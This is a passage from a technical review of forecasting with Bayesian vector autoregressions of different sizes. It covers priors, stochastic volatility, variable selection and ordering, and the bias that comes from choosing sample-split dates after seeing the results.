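The best larger model reduces the MSFE by 28% to 54% relative to the unshrunk small model. Relative to the best small model, its MSFE is 19% to 32% lower one quarter ahead. Four quarters ahead, it is 16% lower for GDP, 2% lower for prices and slightly higher for the interest rate. Even the comparison with the best small model overstates the advantage of the larger models, because the last column shows the best of 15 combinations of size and prior, chosen with hindsight, while the third shows the best of seven.

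The four-quarter results probably say little about size. If a series has variance $\gamma$ and values four quarters apart have correlation $\rho$, a random walk forecast has an MSFE of $2\gamma(1-\rho)$, while always forecasting the mean gives $\gamma$. The ratio of the two is

$$\frac{1}{2(1-\rho)},$$

which is 0.5 when $\rho$ is zero. If the benchmark is a random walk in the transformed series, which the results suggest, ratios of 0.51 to 0.56 mean that the best models did about as well as a constant. Koop finds that small VARs often win at this horizon and attributes this to the value of parsimony in direct forecasts. When there is little to predict, a model does well by staying close to the mean.

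No model size or prior consistently forecasts best. A 3-variable model has the best MSFE in 3 of 12 combinations of target, horizon and window. It has the best log score in 6 of the 12 according to Koop's summary, but one of these is nearly a tie, and the detailed results show a 20-variable model ahead there by 0.5 log points. Adding variables beyond 20 usually changes the MSFE little, as Bańbura and colleagues found, but it can make the predictive density much worse.

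The next table compares one-quarter-ahead price forecasts under two priors, using an expanding window. The conjugate prior of Bańbura and colleagues lets the model estimate all the correlations between shocks, while Litterman's original prior uses a fixed, diagonal $\Sigma$.

| Measure and prior | 3 variables | 20 variables | 40 variables | 168 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative MSFE, conjugate | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
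| Relative MSFE, diagonal | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Sum of log scores, conjugate | −201 | −196 | −210 | −322 |
| Sum of log scores, diagonal | −191 | −182 | −201 | −185 |

With 168 variables, the conjugate prior's point forecasts are only moderately worse than the diagonal prior's, but its log scores are lower by a total of 137 points over 156 quarters, or 0.88 per quarter. Koop attributes the lower scores to a predictive density that is too wide because the conjugate model must estimate 14,196 variances and covariances. If the correct density were normal, a standard deviation almost four times too large would lower the log score by about 0.88 per quarter.

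A standard deviation half the correct size would produce about the same loss, and the timing of the losses suggests that this is at least as likely. According to Koop, the gap opened mainly between 1975 and 1985 and again at the end of the sample, in 2008. Inflation was turbulent in both periods, so a wide density should have gained on a narrow one. With 673 coefficients per equation, the model may have overfitted its training sample and underestimated the size of the shocks, which would have made its density forecasts poor whenever inflation moved sharply.

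### Comparisons that start from a medium-sized model

Carriero and colleagues compared their 18-variable monthly model with a seven-variable one containing unemployment, payrolls, core consumer prices, retail sales, housing starts, industrial production and the federal funds rate. Both models had 13 lags and the same Minnesota prior with the same two additions, so the smaller model was not disadvantaged by a lack of shrinkage, as the 3-variable VAR was.

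The results are much closer. With seven targets and 12 horizons there are 84 comparisons, and the smaller model had the lower RMSFE in 38.1% of them and the better density score in 29.8%. But it was slightly better on average, because it forecast the federal funds rate particularly well. Without the interest rate, the 18-variable model was better in most cases. The larger model's average lead, which shrank under direct forecasting, was probably in the versions in growth rates.

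The euro-area results are similarly close. In Berg and Henzel's comparison, either the 3-variable or the 22-variable system had the better inflation densities, depending on the window used. Whether the 23-variable model beat the 15-variable one in Berg's other study depended on the score.

### Drifting coefficients

A small VAR can also become more flexible by letting its coefficients change over time, which may compensate for missing variables. Suppose next quarter's growth depends on $x$ and $z$, each with a constant coefficient of 0.5, and $z$ equals $\rho x$ plus noise. A model that includes only $x$ will have a coefficient of $0.5 + 0.5\rho$. If $\rho$ rises from 0 to 0.8 over the years, this coefficient drifts from 0.5 to 0.9, even though the coefficients in the model with both variables stay constant.

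*Sophisticated and small versus simple and sizeable* tests whether drifting coefficients and additional variables can replace each other. It compares stochastic volatility models with 3, 7 and 15 variables for the euro area, the United Kingdom and the United States. Drifting coefficients improved one-quarter-ahead density forecasts in the small models. As the number of variables grew, the VAR with constant coefficients became more competitive, and it tended to do best in the largest datasets.

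We would expect this if the drift in small models partly reflects omitted variables, but also if the drifting model became too hard to estimate as variables were added. With two lags, a 3-variable VAR has 18 lag coefficients and a 15-variable VAR has 450, and the drifting model has to estimate how each one changes over the sample.

The results for different priors suggest that estimation is at least part of the reason. The study writes each coefficient as a starting value plus a random walk multiplied by a standard deviation:

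$$b_t = b_0 + \sqrt{\omega}\,\tilde b_t.$$

If $\omega = 0$, the coefficient is constant. Two new priors shrink both $b_0$ and $\sqrt{\omega}$ towards zero, more strongly at longer lags, so coefficients drift much only where there is clear evidence of change. The prior with less shrinkage did well in the small models, while the one with more shrinkage was better in the large ones and came close to the constant-coefficient VAR. Both limited how much forecasts worsened during the global financial crisis. A large model can therefore have drifting coefficients without forecasting badly, but in these data they improved its forecasts little.

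*Bayesian estimation of large dimensional time varying VARs using copulas* reports scores for three common targets, on which the VAR lost accuracy as it grew and the VARMA gained slightly. The VAR should have gained more from the added variables. If a set of variables follows a VAR, a subset of them generally follows a VARMA, because the effects of the missing variables appear as lagged shocks, so a small VARMA should lose less from omitting variables than a small VAR. In the VAR, the error from estimating more coefficients evidently outweighed any benefit from the added information.

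### Stochastic volatility at different sizes

*Comparing Stochastic Volatility Specifications for Large Bayesian VARs* estimates models with 7, 15 and 30 quarterly US variables and scores them from 1975 to 2019 with an expanding window. The table gives sums of joint log scores. These scores cover every variable in the model, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Variables and horizon | Constant variances | One common volatility | Separate volatilities | Factor volatility |
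|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 1 quarter | −1,858 | −1,719 | −1,625 | −1,613 |
| 15, 1 quarter | −5,070 | −4,764 | −4,612 | −4,604 |
| 30, 1 quarter | −11,271 | −8,579 | −8,035 | −8,424 |
| 7, 4 quarters | −2,573 | −2,321 | −2,311 | −2,312 |
| 15, 4 quarters | −6,243 | −5,631 | −5,821 | −5,772 |
| 30, 4 quarters | −15,715 | −10,030 | −11,739 | −11,348 |

Every form of stochastic volatility beats constant variances at every model size. The advantage appears much larger with 30 variables, but the constant-variance model's one-quarter score at that size is hard to reconcile with the study's marginal likelihoods. In logs, these are sums of one-step log scores over the whole sample, so the gaps between models should be similar. With seven variables, the common-volatility model leads the constant-variance model by 173 log points in marginal likelihood and 139 in the scores from 1975. With 15 variables,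 the leads are 301 and 306, but with 30 they are 759 and 2,692. Both 30-variable figures can be right only if the constant-variance model was about 1,930 log points ahead before 1975.

The marginal likelihoods are a safer guide to the effect of size. In all three models, a common volatility factor raises the marginal likelihood by roughly 0.1 log points per variable per quarter, so adding variables does not make stochastic volatility less useful. This makes sense because extra lags mainly move the centre of a predictive density, and a constant-variance model can barely widen it in a crisis.

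Models with more flexible volatility forecast better one quarter ahead, but part of this gain comes from the prior. The models with separate or factor volatilities can shrink other variables' lags more than own lags, which the conjugate prior in the common-volatility model doesn't allow. When the study removed this difference, the flexible models performed about as well as the common-volatility model. Four quarters ahead, the common-volatility model has the best scores with 15 and 30 variables. A forecaster who wants good one-year density forecasts from a large VAR may therefore be better off with the simpler model.

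The choice of volatility model can also change forecast rankings when the number of variables stays at 20. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* compares a standard VAR with separate volatilities against models in which a few factors drive the common shocks and volatility can affect the forecasts themselves. In early 2008, most of the factor models did worse than the standard VAR one quarter ahead, but they overtook it within a few quarters for most of the variables examined closely. During the pandemic, however, their four-quarter point forecasts of two producer price series were consistently worse. If two studies use different volatility models, such differences can easily obscure the effect of adding variables.

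### Panels with as many series as quarters

*Bayesian precision factor models for high-dimensional macroeconomic time series* (Dunson, 2026) compares methods on panels of 29 and 100 US series. It estimates each model once on the 100 quarters from 1996 to 2020. Then, in each quarter from 2021 to 2025, it hides about 30% of the series and predicts them from the others in the same quarter, so the exercise is not a forecast comparison. The results show which estimators continue to work when the panel grows, but not whether 100 variables are better than 29, because the series scored differ between the two panels.

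| Method | Squared error, 29 series | Squared error, 100 series |
|---|---|---|
| VAR with factor structure for the inverse covariance matrix | 0.573 | 0.563 |
| VAR, then a sparse inverse covariance matrix | 0.560 | 0.592 |
| VAR with factor stochastic volatility | 0.568 | 218.8 |
| Sample covariance matrix | 0.611 | 1.887 |
| Random walk | 0.891 | 1.113 |

With 29 series, the three VAR methods in the table are statistically indistinguishable. With 100, the factor stochastic volatility model fails completely. Predicting hidden series requires the inverse of the shock covariance matrix. Dunson attributes the failure to estimating the covariance matrix and then inverting it, which magnifies small errors. The comparison somewhat disadvantages this model, because its long simulations crashed and Dunson had to use shorter ones. Joint log scores also need the inverse covariance matrix, although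 ordinary forecasts do not, so a similar problem could affect density comparisons in very large VARs.

Even with 29 series, Dunson could not use an unrestricted VAR with one lag. Most posterior draws implied explosive behaviour, although the data were in stationary form and the prior shrank the coefficients heavily. For the reported results of the new method, Dunson therefore restricted the coefficient matrix to rank three, so only three combinations of last quarter's variables affect the forecasts. When the sample is this short, a prior that shrinks each coefficient separately may not be enough to prevent explosive draws.

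### Omitted information, common factors and volatility

The simplest explanation for the gains up to 20 variables is that small models leave out useful predictors. Carriero and colleagues found some evidence for this when they chose lags by marginal likelihood. The seven-variable model used seven lags for the first quarter of the forecast origins and eight for the second, about twice as many as the 18-variable model. They suggest that the smaller model needs longer lags to make up for the variables it lacks. Their large model's advantage is smaller under direct forecasting, which also fits this explanation.

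Bańbura and colleagues point to collinearity to explain why a VAR with 131 variables and ten years of data forecasts well, and why the gains from adding variables fade after 20. Many series carry the same signal, which survives strong shrinkage. Omitted information alone does not explain either result.

The mechanism is easiest to see with one lag, uncorrelated shocks of variance 1 and a prior centred on zero. The regressors can be rearranged into uncorrelated combinations called principal components. The estimated effect of each component is its least-squares value multiplied by

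$$\frac{Te}{Te + 1/\lambda^2},$$

where $T$ is the number of observations and $e$ is the variance of the component. Suppose every series has variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.4. The first component, which is essentially the average of all the series, then has variance $1 + 0.4(n-1)$, and each of the others has variance 0.6. The table applies the values of $\lambda$ from Bańbura and colleagues to 120 observations.

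| Variables | $\lambda$ | Weight on the common component | Weight on each other component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.262 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.108 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 131 | 0.035 | 0.89 | 0.08 |

In the largest model, the prior removes most of the influence of movements specific to a few series but leaves the common movement nearly intact. The VAR therefore forecasts much like a common-factor model.

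The same example can account for the plateau. If a single factor causes the correlation of 0.4, the average of $n$ series explains a share $0.4n/(0.4n + 0.6)$ of the factor's variance. This is 67% with 3 series, 82% with 7, 93% with 20 and 99% with 131, so series beyond the first 20 add little information about the factor. The correlation is realistic for US data, since the first principal component in Dunson's training sample explains 44% of the variance of 29 series and 41% of the variance of 100. These shares may be somewhat inflated, because nearly all series moved sharply at the start of the pandemic.

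Bańbura and colleagues also tested a factor model, adding three factors extracted from the 131 series to the 3-variable VAR and choosing the lags by BIC. Its relative MSFE for employment was 0.52 one month ahead and 0.84 a year ahead. For employment, adding the factors produced 68% to 84% of the improvement that the 131-variable model made over the 3-variable VAR with BIC lags, depending on the horizon. For prices it produced only 17% to 60%, so the large VAR seems to use some information about inflation that the three factors don't capture.

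Factor models did less well in Koop's study, where they never had the best forecast. But Koop estimated them without shrinkage, and the version with four lags of each factor had a relative MSFE of 7.06 for GDP four quarters ahead with rolling windows. These models are another weak baseline, so their results provide little evidence about whether common factors explain the success of large VARs.

Better volatility modelling can partly substitute for a larger model when forecasts are scored on the whole density. Suppose that a small model omits a predictor whose contribution to growth has variance 0.25 in 90% of quarters and 8 in the other 10%, while the remaining shock always has variance 1. If the small model assumes constant variances, its expected log score is 0.35 below that of a model that includes the predictor. If stochastic volatility allowed it to track its changing error variance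 perfectly, the gap would be 0.21, about 40% smaller, even though the model would still omit the predictor.

The small model's MSFE would still be 2.03 instead of 1, because widening the density does not correct its centre. Log score comparisons may therefore show a smaller benefit from added variables when all the models have stochastic volatility. The improvements in MSFE from 3 to 20 variables need another explanation, because Bańbura and colleagues and Koop obtained them with constant variances at every size.

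## Choosing the variables

A researcher who compares VARs of different sizes has to choose which variables enter each model, which variables' forecasts to score, and whether to use levels or growth rates. These choices often appear together in a single data table, but each can change which model scores best.

### Which variables count in the score

Carriero and colleagues compared models with 7 and 18 variables. The seven-variable model did slightly better on average, but only because of the federal funds rate, which accounts for 12 of the 84 combinations of variable and horizon. If the small model did better in all 12, it did better in just 20 of the other 72 for point forecasts and 13 for density forecasts.

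When results are averaged across target variables, a few large gains can outweigh many small losses. Suppose a small model's errors are 2% higher than a large model's for six targets and 15% lower for the seventh. On average, the small model's errors are 0.4% lower. Many studies evaluate forecasts of only output, inflation and a short-term interest rate. If the interest rate is the target with the 15% gain, the small model's errors are 3.7% lower on average across these three, because the rate has a third of the weight instead of a seventh.

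Neither the average nor the count of wins is the right summary for everyone. A bond trader may care mostly about the interest rate, while a central bank that sets the rate may care more about employment and prices.

### Which variables enter the model

Two models with the same number of variables can contain quite different information. The seven-variable model of Bańbura and colleagues forecast the federal funds rate a year ahead much worse than their 20-variable one, whereas the seven-variable model of Carriero and colleagues forecast that rate especially well. The two small models have only employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate in common. The remaining variables are mainly monetary in the first model and measure economic activity in the second. The Federal Reserve responds to the business cycle, so measures of activity may be more useful for predicting its decisions. The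 studies also cover different years and use different training windows, so the variables may not explain the whole contrast.

Adding a variable can also shorten the training sample. Most of the US series that Carriero and colleagues used are available from before 1973, but their exchange rate index starts in 1973, so they use all 18 series only from that year.

### How the variables are transformed

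A variable's transformation can affect the score as well as the model. Suppose model A's errors for growth in two successive months each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, while model B's each have variance 1.2 and a correlation of −0.2. Model A forecasts monthly growth better, but model B forecasts the level after two months better. The error in the level is the sum of the two growth errors, and its variance is 3 for model A and 1.92 for model B.

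Carriero and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by scoring trending variables in growth rates even when the model used levels. In their US comparison, growth rates did slightly better than levels on average but did worse in most combinations, so the result depends on how it is summarized, as in their comparison of model sizes.

They repeated most of their tests for Canada, France and the United Kingdom, with nine variables per country: unemployment, employment, industrial production, consumer prices, the oil price, the exchange rate, stock prices, the policy rate and a ten-year bond yield. Levels and growth rates were about equally accurate for Canada and France. For the UK, levels were better by about 2% in RMSFE and 5 in the density score (log points times 100), and did better in about 60% of the combinations.

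The other results mostly held for Canada and the UK. Choosing the tightness by marginal likelihood improved the RMSFE in 89.8% of the combinations for both countries, but the median gains were only 1.15% for Canada and 0.83% for the UK. Choosing the number of lags gave median gains of 0.73% and 1.74%. Direct forecasts were slightly worse on average than iterated ones, and Litterman's original prior had no clear advantage. Each country had only one model, with nine variables, so these tests can't show the effect of model size. The finding that the small model's average depends on the interest rate is therefore based only on US data.

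### Selection with hindsight

Anyone who chooses the variables for a small model because economists now know they are important is using information from the evaluation sample. Someone building a four-variable VAR today might add a corporate bond spread to output, inflation and the policy rate, because spreads widened sharply in the financial crisis. If the evaluation includes 2008, the model's measured accuracy partly reflects a choice that few forecasters would have made in 2000.

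Forecasters' choice of variables changes over time. Litterman's original forecasting model for the US had six variables: the Treasury bill rate, the M1 money stock, the price deflator for gross national product (GNP), real GNP, real investment and the unemployment rate. A forecaster today would probably leave out M1. Unlike Litterman's list, today's list would introduce hindsight about the variables if it were evaluated on data from the 1990s onwards.

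Searching over variable sets has the same effect even if the researcher has no particular variable in mind. Independent 5% tests of 20 equally good sets have a 64% chance ($1 - 0.95^{20}$) of producing at least one false winner, as with the 20 models discussed earlier. Candidate sets usually overlap, so their results are correlated and the chance is smaller. If every pair of $t$-ratios has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 34% for one-sided tests.

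The spurious gain can also be large. When no set has a real advantage, the largest of 20 independent $t$-ratios is still 1.87 on average. In the earlier example of a Diebold-Mariano test, with 100 forecasts and a standard error of 0.06, the best-scoring set would appear to beat the benchmark by about 0.11. Tests that allow for a search can correct for this, but only if the researcher reports every set they tried. A simpler safeguard is to choose the variables on the first part of the sample and score their forecasts on the rest.

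### Testing which variables can be left out

Jarociński and Maćkowiak (2013), in *Granger-Causal-Priority and Choice of Variables in Vector Autoregressions*, offer a formal alternative to choosing variables by judgement. They start from a large VAR with every candidate variable and ask which ones a forecaster could drop without changing the forecasts of the target variables.

Granger causality does not settle which variables to include. A variable $z$ does not Granger-cause $x$ if the lags of $z$ have zero coefficients in the equation for $x$, but $z$ may still affect a third variable $w$ that affects $x$. With one lag and coefficients of 0.6 from $z$ to $w$ and 0.5 from $w$ to $x$, a rise of 1 in $z$ leaves next period's forecast of $x$ unchanged and raises the forecast for the period after that by 0.3.

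Jarociński and Maćkowiak therefore use a stronger condition, Granger-causal priority. The targets are Granger-causally prior to $z$ if the variables can be split into two groups, with the targets in $y_1$ and $z$ in $y_2$, such that no lag of $y_2$ appears in any equation for $y_1$. With one lag, the model is

$$\begin{pmatrix} y_{1,t} \\ y_{2,t} \end{pmatrix} = c + \begin{pmatrix} B_{11} & 0 \\ B_{21} & B_{22} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} y_{1,t-1} \\ y_{2,t-1} \end{pmatrix} + u_t.$$

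The dynamics of the first group then do not depend on the second, so a VAR containing only $y_1$ gives the same forecasts of the targets at every horizon as a VAR containing both groups. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a variable that fails it may still be useless for forecasting the targets.

For each split, the method calculates a Bayes factor for the restriction that the upper-right block, $B_{12}$, is zero:

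$$\frac{p(B_{12} = 0 \mid \text{data})}{p(B_{12} = 0)}.$$

If the posterior density at zero is five times the prior density, the Bayes factor is five to one in favour of the restriction. With a conjugate prior, both densities have explicit formulas. The probability that the forecaster can omit $z$ is the total posterior weight of the splits that put $z$ in the second group.

Jarociński and Maćkowiak apply the method to output, the price level and a short-term interest rate, with 38 other candidate variables, for both the euro area and the US. The candidates can be split in $2^{38}$ ways, about 275 billion, so they use an MCMC algorithm that concentrates on the more probable splits and takes about an hour. In both economies, there is strong evidence for keeping business surveys, the change in inventories, the two-year government bond yield and the oil price. House prices, the dollar-euro exchange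 rate and government debt appear dispensable.

The ranking of the variables is more stable than the number to keep. The best split keeps 20 of the 38 candidates for the euro area and 19 for the US, but this number ranges from 11 to 32 depending on the prior, the lags and the sample.

The table compares forecasts from three VARs. All three contain the target variables. One adds the ten highest-ranked candidates, another the ten lowest-ranked, and the third all 38. The table gives root mean squared errors relative to those of a random walk with drift.

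| Target and horizon | Euro area, bottom 10 | Euro area, top 10 | Euro area, all | US, bottom 10 | US, top 10 | US, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, 1 quarter | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Interest rate, 1 quarter | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1.04 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Output, 1 year | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Interest rate, 1 year | 1.14 | 1.04 | 1.36 | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

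For the US, the choice of which ten variables to add matters much more than whether to add ten or 38. A study that happened to choose the bottom ten for its 13-variable model would conclude that 41 variables are much better than 13, while one that chose the top ten would find little difference, or a small advantage for 13.

These forecasts were not fully out-of-sample, however. The ranking uses data from 1999 to 2012, which cover all the forecast origins (1999 to 2010), so the top ten had an advantage. That advantage may have been modest, since the ranking changed little across subsamples, with rank correlations above 0.9. The table also omits inflation, and including it would make the case for the top ten look weaker. Jarociński and Maćkowiak explain that the random walk beat all three VARs for inflation, and that the ranking of the VARs varied across horizons and between the two economies.

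### Overall fit or fit for the targets

Ding and Karlsson object that this method measures the fit of the whole large VAR instead of its fit for the variables of interest. The best euro-area split has 23 variables in the first group and 18 in the second. With one lag, it sets 23 × 18 = 414 coefficients to zero, and only 54 of them are in the equations for the three targets. A candidate can therefore be selected mainly because it helps predict non-target variables such as imports or consumer confidence.

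Jarociński and Maćkowiak reply that the marginal likelihood uses all the data and gives a single answer for all horizons, whereas a score for the targets alone can select different variables at each horizon. The other 360 coefficients can also matter for the targets beyond one step ahead, as in the example with $x$, $w$ and $z$. Unlike target-only scores, their measure also gives posterior probabilities.

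These are good reasons when a model has many uses. When models are compared on only three targets, the marginal log score is more suitable, because a variable with a tiny indirect effect can add more estimation noise than information. Jarociński and Maćkowiak point out that a target-only measure hardly distinguishes useful predictors from useless ones if it integrates out the whole history of the other variables, because it then never uses their observed lags. Ding and Karlsson propose a measure that avoids this problem by conditioning each one-step density on the observed lags of every variable.

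### Selecting again at each forecast origin

Either criterion gives a fair evaluation if the researcher applies it at each forecast origin, using only the data available then. The selected variables may change from one origin to the next, so the score measures the selection rule and the model together. Repeating Jarociński and Maćkowiak's one-hour search at all 48 of their origins would take about two days per economy. The early selections would be less reliable because the first would use about 40 quarters of data for 41 variables.

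Variables can also be selected during estimation. Korobilis (2008), in *Forecasting in vector autoregressions with many predictors*, forecasts eight US variables from their own lags and a few factors that summarise 124 other monthly series. Each coefficient has an indicator that is 1 if the coefficient is free and 0 if the prior holds it at or near zero, so a predictor can enter some equations and not others. The algorithm draws the indicators along with the other parameters, and the forecast therefore averages over many combinations of predictors.

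A simple example shows how the data determine an indicator. Suppose a coefficient has equal prior probabilities of being exactly zero or drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The probability that the coefficient belongs in the model is then 24% if the estimate is 0.1, 57% if it is 0.2 and 94% if it is 0.3. Korobilis reports that this approach improves out-of-sample results in large specifications that would otherwise have too many parameters.

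Another option is to screen the predictors before estimating the model. Jean Boivin and Serena Ng suggested in 2006 that a factor model can forecast better if its variables are selected for their relationship with the target, as Carriero and colleagues note. Extra series can add noise even to a simple average. If four series each equal the business cycle plus independent noise with variance 1, the noise in their average has a variance of 0.25. Adding four more with a noise variance of 9 raises it to 0.625.

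Screening also has to happen inside the loop. If 130 candidates have no relation to the target, six or seven will still pass a 5% test by chance. If the screen used the full sample, these would be variables that happened to move with the target during the evaluation years.

Some hindsight remains even when the researcher selects variables inside the recursive loop, because the list of candidates is still drawn up today. A standard database such as FRED-MD limits this problem, since its compilers did not choose the series for a particular forecast comparison.

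### Variable order and predictive densities

The order of the variables is a further choice in the stochastic volatility models that rely on a triangular matrix. These models build the shocks $u_t$ one variable at a time from independent shocks $\varepsilon_t$:

$$u_{1,t} = \varepsilon_{1,t}, \qquad u_{2,t} = \varepsilon_{2,t} - b_{21}u_{1,t}, \qquad u_{3,t} = \varepsilon_{3,t} - b_{31}u_{1,t} - b_{32}u_{2,t},$$

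and so on. Each variable's shock includes the shocks of all the variables before it. Chan, Koop and Yu (2021), in *Large Order-Invariant Bayesian VARs with Stochastic Volatility*, show what this implies before the model sees any data. If every $\varepsilon$ has variance 1 and every $b$ has an independent standard normal prior, the shock variances are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to $2^{n-1}$ for the last variable. In a 20-variable model, the last variable has a prior variance 524,288 times that of the first.

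The shape of the density also changes. Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Shin (2021), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Variable Ordering in Multivariate Stochastic Volatility Models*, point out that in a two-variable version the first variable has a normal density, with a kurtosis (a measure of tail weight) of 3, and the second has fatter tails, with a kurtosis of 4.5.

The order can therefore bias a comparison of model sizes. If three target variables come first in the small model and last in a 20-variable one, their prior variances rise from 1, 2 and 4 to more than 130,000 each. The data will correct much of this, but any effect that remains in the predictive densities comes from the ordering rather than from the information in the added variables.

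Arias and colleagues estimated a four-variable US model under all 24 orderings and forecast from 120 quarters. For inflation one quarter ahead, the root mean squared error was 0.59 or 0.60 under every ordering. The error varied most, in relative terms, for inflation eight quarters ahead, where it ranged from 0.85 to 0.95. The predictive densities were more sensitive to the ordering, and no single ordering gave the best log scores for every variable. Another version of *Macroeconomic forecasting and variable ordering in multivariate stochastic volatility models* reports that the ordering with the best log score for a variable tends to put that variable first, and the ordering with the worst tends to put it last.

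Chan and colleagues propose a model that lets every shock depend on every other, so no variable comes first. The data can determine all these relationships only because volatility changes over time. They compared this model's forecasts from 1970 to 2019 with those of the conventional model, using 20 monthly US series. The table gives average log scores. The original order puts the four targets first, and the reversed order last.

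| Target and horizon | Original order | Reversed order | Order-invariant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production, 1 month | 2.07 | 1.52 | 3.66 |
| Unemployment, 1 month | −0.01 | −0.12 | 0.46 |
| Inflation, 1 month | 2.21 | 1.81 | 4.82 |
| Federal funds rate, 1 month | 0.22 | −0.33 | 0.29 |
| Federal funds rate, 12 months | −16.70 | −12.47 | −13.47 |

Reversing the order of the variables lowers every one-month score by 0.12 to 0.55, but raises the 12-month score for the federal funds rate. It changes the RMSFEs for unemployment and the federal funds rate by at most about 2%. It also raises the estimated shrinkage parameter for other variables' lags by 84%, which means a looser prior.

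The order-invariant model's large leads for industrial production and inflation probably have another cause besides ordering. For industrial production, a normal density with the same centre and a constant standard deviation equal to the RMSFE would score about 3.5, far above the conventional model under either order. The conventional model may have handled the scale of these series poorly, since their monthly changes are well below 0.01 and it lacks the free scale parameters of the order-invariant model. For the federal funds rate a year ahead, such a constant density would score about −2.2, more than 10 points better than any model in the table. The difference between the two orders is therefore cleaner evidence about ordering than the order-invariant model's lead.

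Removing the dependence on order does not guarantee good forecasts. Of the three order-invariant models that Arias and colleagues tested, one had clearly worse predictive densities than the conventional model. The other two, which model standard deviations and correlations separately, did about as well as the conventional model's median ordering. Wu and Koop (2023), in *Estimating the ordering of variables in a VAR*, instead estimate the order along with the other parameters, which gave better forecasts than a fixed order.

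### Reporting how much the choice matters

The simplest safeguard is to report results for every target at every horizon, and to give the median and the share of forecasts that beat the benchmark alongside the average. Readers can then see whether one variable accounts for the overall result, and can apply their own weights. The table should include targets for which every model forecast worse than the benchmark.

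Random subsets show whether a result depends on the particular variables in a model. For example, a researcher could keep three targets, draw 17 of the other 123 series in FRED-MD at random, run the full evaluation, and repeat this 200 times. If the median 20-variable model beats the small one, extra variables help in general. If only the researcher's own set beats it, the success comes from the selection, which may reflect economic insight or hindsight. With 400 forecast origins, this requires 80,000 estimations, which is feasible with a conjugate prior but not with most stochastic volatility models. If the small model contains any variables besides the targets, those need to be drawn at random too.

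Random orderings serve the same purpose for models that depend on the order. According to Arias and colleagues, the 2019 study of large VARs by Carriero, Clark and Marcellino compared predictive densities under 1,000 random orderings of 20 variables, though only for a single date. There are $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible orderings, but the precision depends on the number drawn, not the fraction sampled. A sample of 1,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one of the most extreme 0.3% of orderings. Running even 20 or 30 orderings through the whole evaluation would show whether the gap between two models is larger than the spread that ordering alone produces.

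## Choosing the years for training and scoring

The researcher must also choose the split date, which separates the years used only for training from the years that are scored. This choice alone can determine which model scores better. Suppose a 20-variable VAR captures a predictable part of output growth that a 3-variable VAR misses, but estimating its extra coefficients adds 0.2 to its expected squared error. If that predictable part had a variance of 1 until the end of 1984 and 0.1 afterwards, the large model's expected squared error would be 0.8 lower than the small model's in the early years and 0.1 higher in the later ones. An evaluation from 1970 to 2003 would then favour the large model by about 0.30 on average, while one that starts in 1985 would favour the small model.

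### Searching over split dates

Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, work out what happens when researchers pick the split after seeing the results. They compare a small regression with a larger one that nests it, using least squares and an expanding window. Let $\rho = R/T$ be the share of the data before the first forecast. The test statistic is the total reduction in squared error from using the larger model, divided by the error variance:

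$$S(\rho) = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma^2}\sum_{t=R+1}^{T}\left[e_{\text{small},t}^2 - e_{\text{large},t}^2\right].$$

If the larger model has one extra coefficient and its true value is zero, then in large samples $S(\rho)$ behaves like

$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\big(Z_1^2 - Z_2^2\big) + \ln\rho,$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. This is the distribution given earlier for the estimated mean, rewritten so that the two variables are no longer correlated. With $q$ extra coefficients and a constant error variance, the limit is the sum of $q$ independent copies. For $q = 2$, the critical value at significance level $\alpha$ has an explicit formula:

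$$2\left[\ln\rho - \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\ln(2\alpha)\right].$$

The 5% critical value is 1.25 for a split at 90% of the sample, 1.87 at 50% and −0.24 at 10%. With a very early split, the test can therefore reject in favour of the larger model even when that model's squared errors were slightly higher. Like the other population-level tests, it checks only whether the extra coefficients are zero.

These critical values are valid only if the researcher fixes the split in advance. Hansen and Timmermann simulated a researcher who tries every split from 10% to 90% of the sample and reports the smallest p-value. The table shows how often this search finds a significant result when the extra predictors are useless.

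| Extra predictors | Nominal 10% test | Nominal 5% test | Nominal 1% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.8% | 14.8% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 31.2% | 17.2% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 22.0% | 5.5% |

The false findings tend to come from late splits, which leave a short evaluation sample. Searching only among splits between 80% and 90% of the sample pushes the rejection rate of a 5% test above 10%. This is probably because the evaluation samples of late splits overlap less. Moving the split from 10% to 20% of the data removes a ninth of the forecasts, whereas moving it from 80% to 90% removes half of them, so the result is more likely to change by chance. The same bias can arise without dishonesty, because a research community may try many splits even if each author tries only one.

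Early splits also make it easier to detect predictors that do help. Subtracting $q\ln\rho$ from $S(\rho)$ and dividing by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ gives a statistic with the same null distribution at every split. With one extra coefficient, that distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 2. If the series has a true mean of $\beta$ and the small model forecasts zero, the mean of the statistic rises to

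$$\frac{T\beta^2}{\sigma^2}\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

With 400 observations and a mean of 0.15 standard deviations, this is 8.5 for a split at 10%, 6.4 at 50% and 2.8 at 90%. The true coefficient also adds a random term, so these means do not determine the test's power exactly, but power does fall as the split moves later in Hansen and Timmermann's simulations.

Their corrected test accounts for the search across splits by comparing the smallest p-value from all the splits with the distribution of smallest p-values in simulated data without predictability. With one extra predictor, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3% to be significant at the 5% level, and below 2.9% at the 10% level. For three or more predictors, the published 5% threshold is 0.1%, which conflicts with the paper's rejection rates. With four useless predictors, the smallest p-value falls below 1% in 5.3% of samples, so the threshold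 should be just under 1%.

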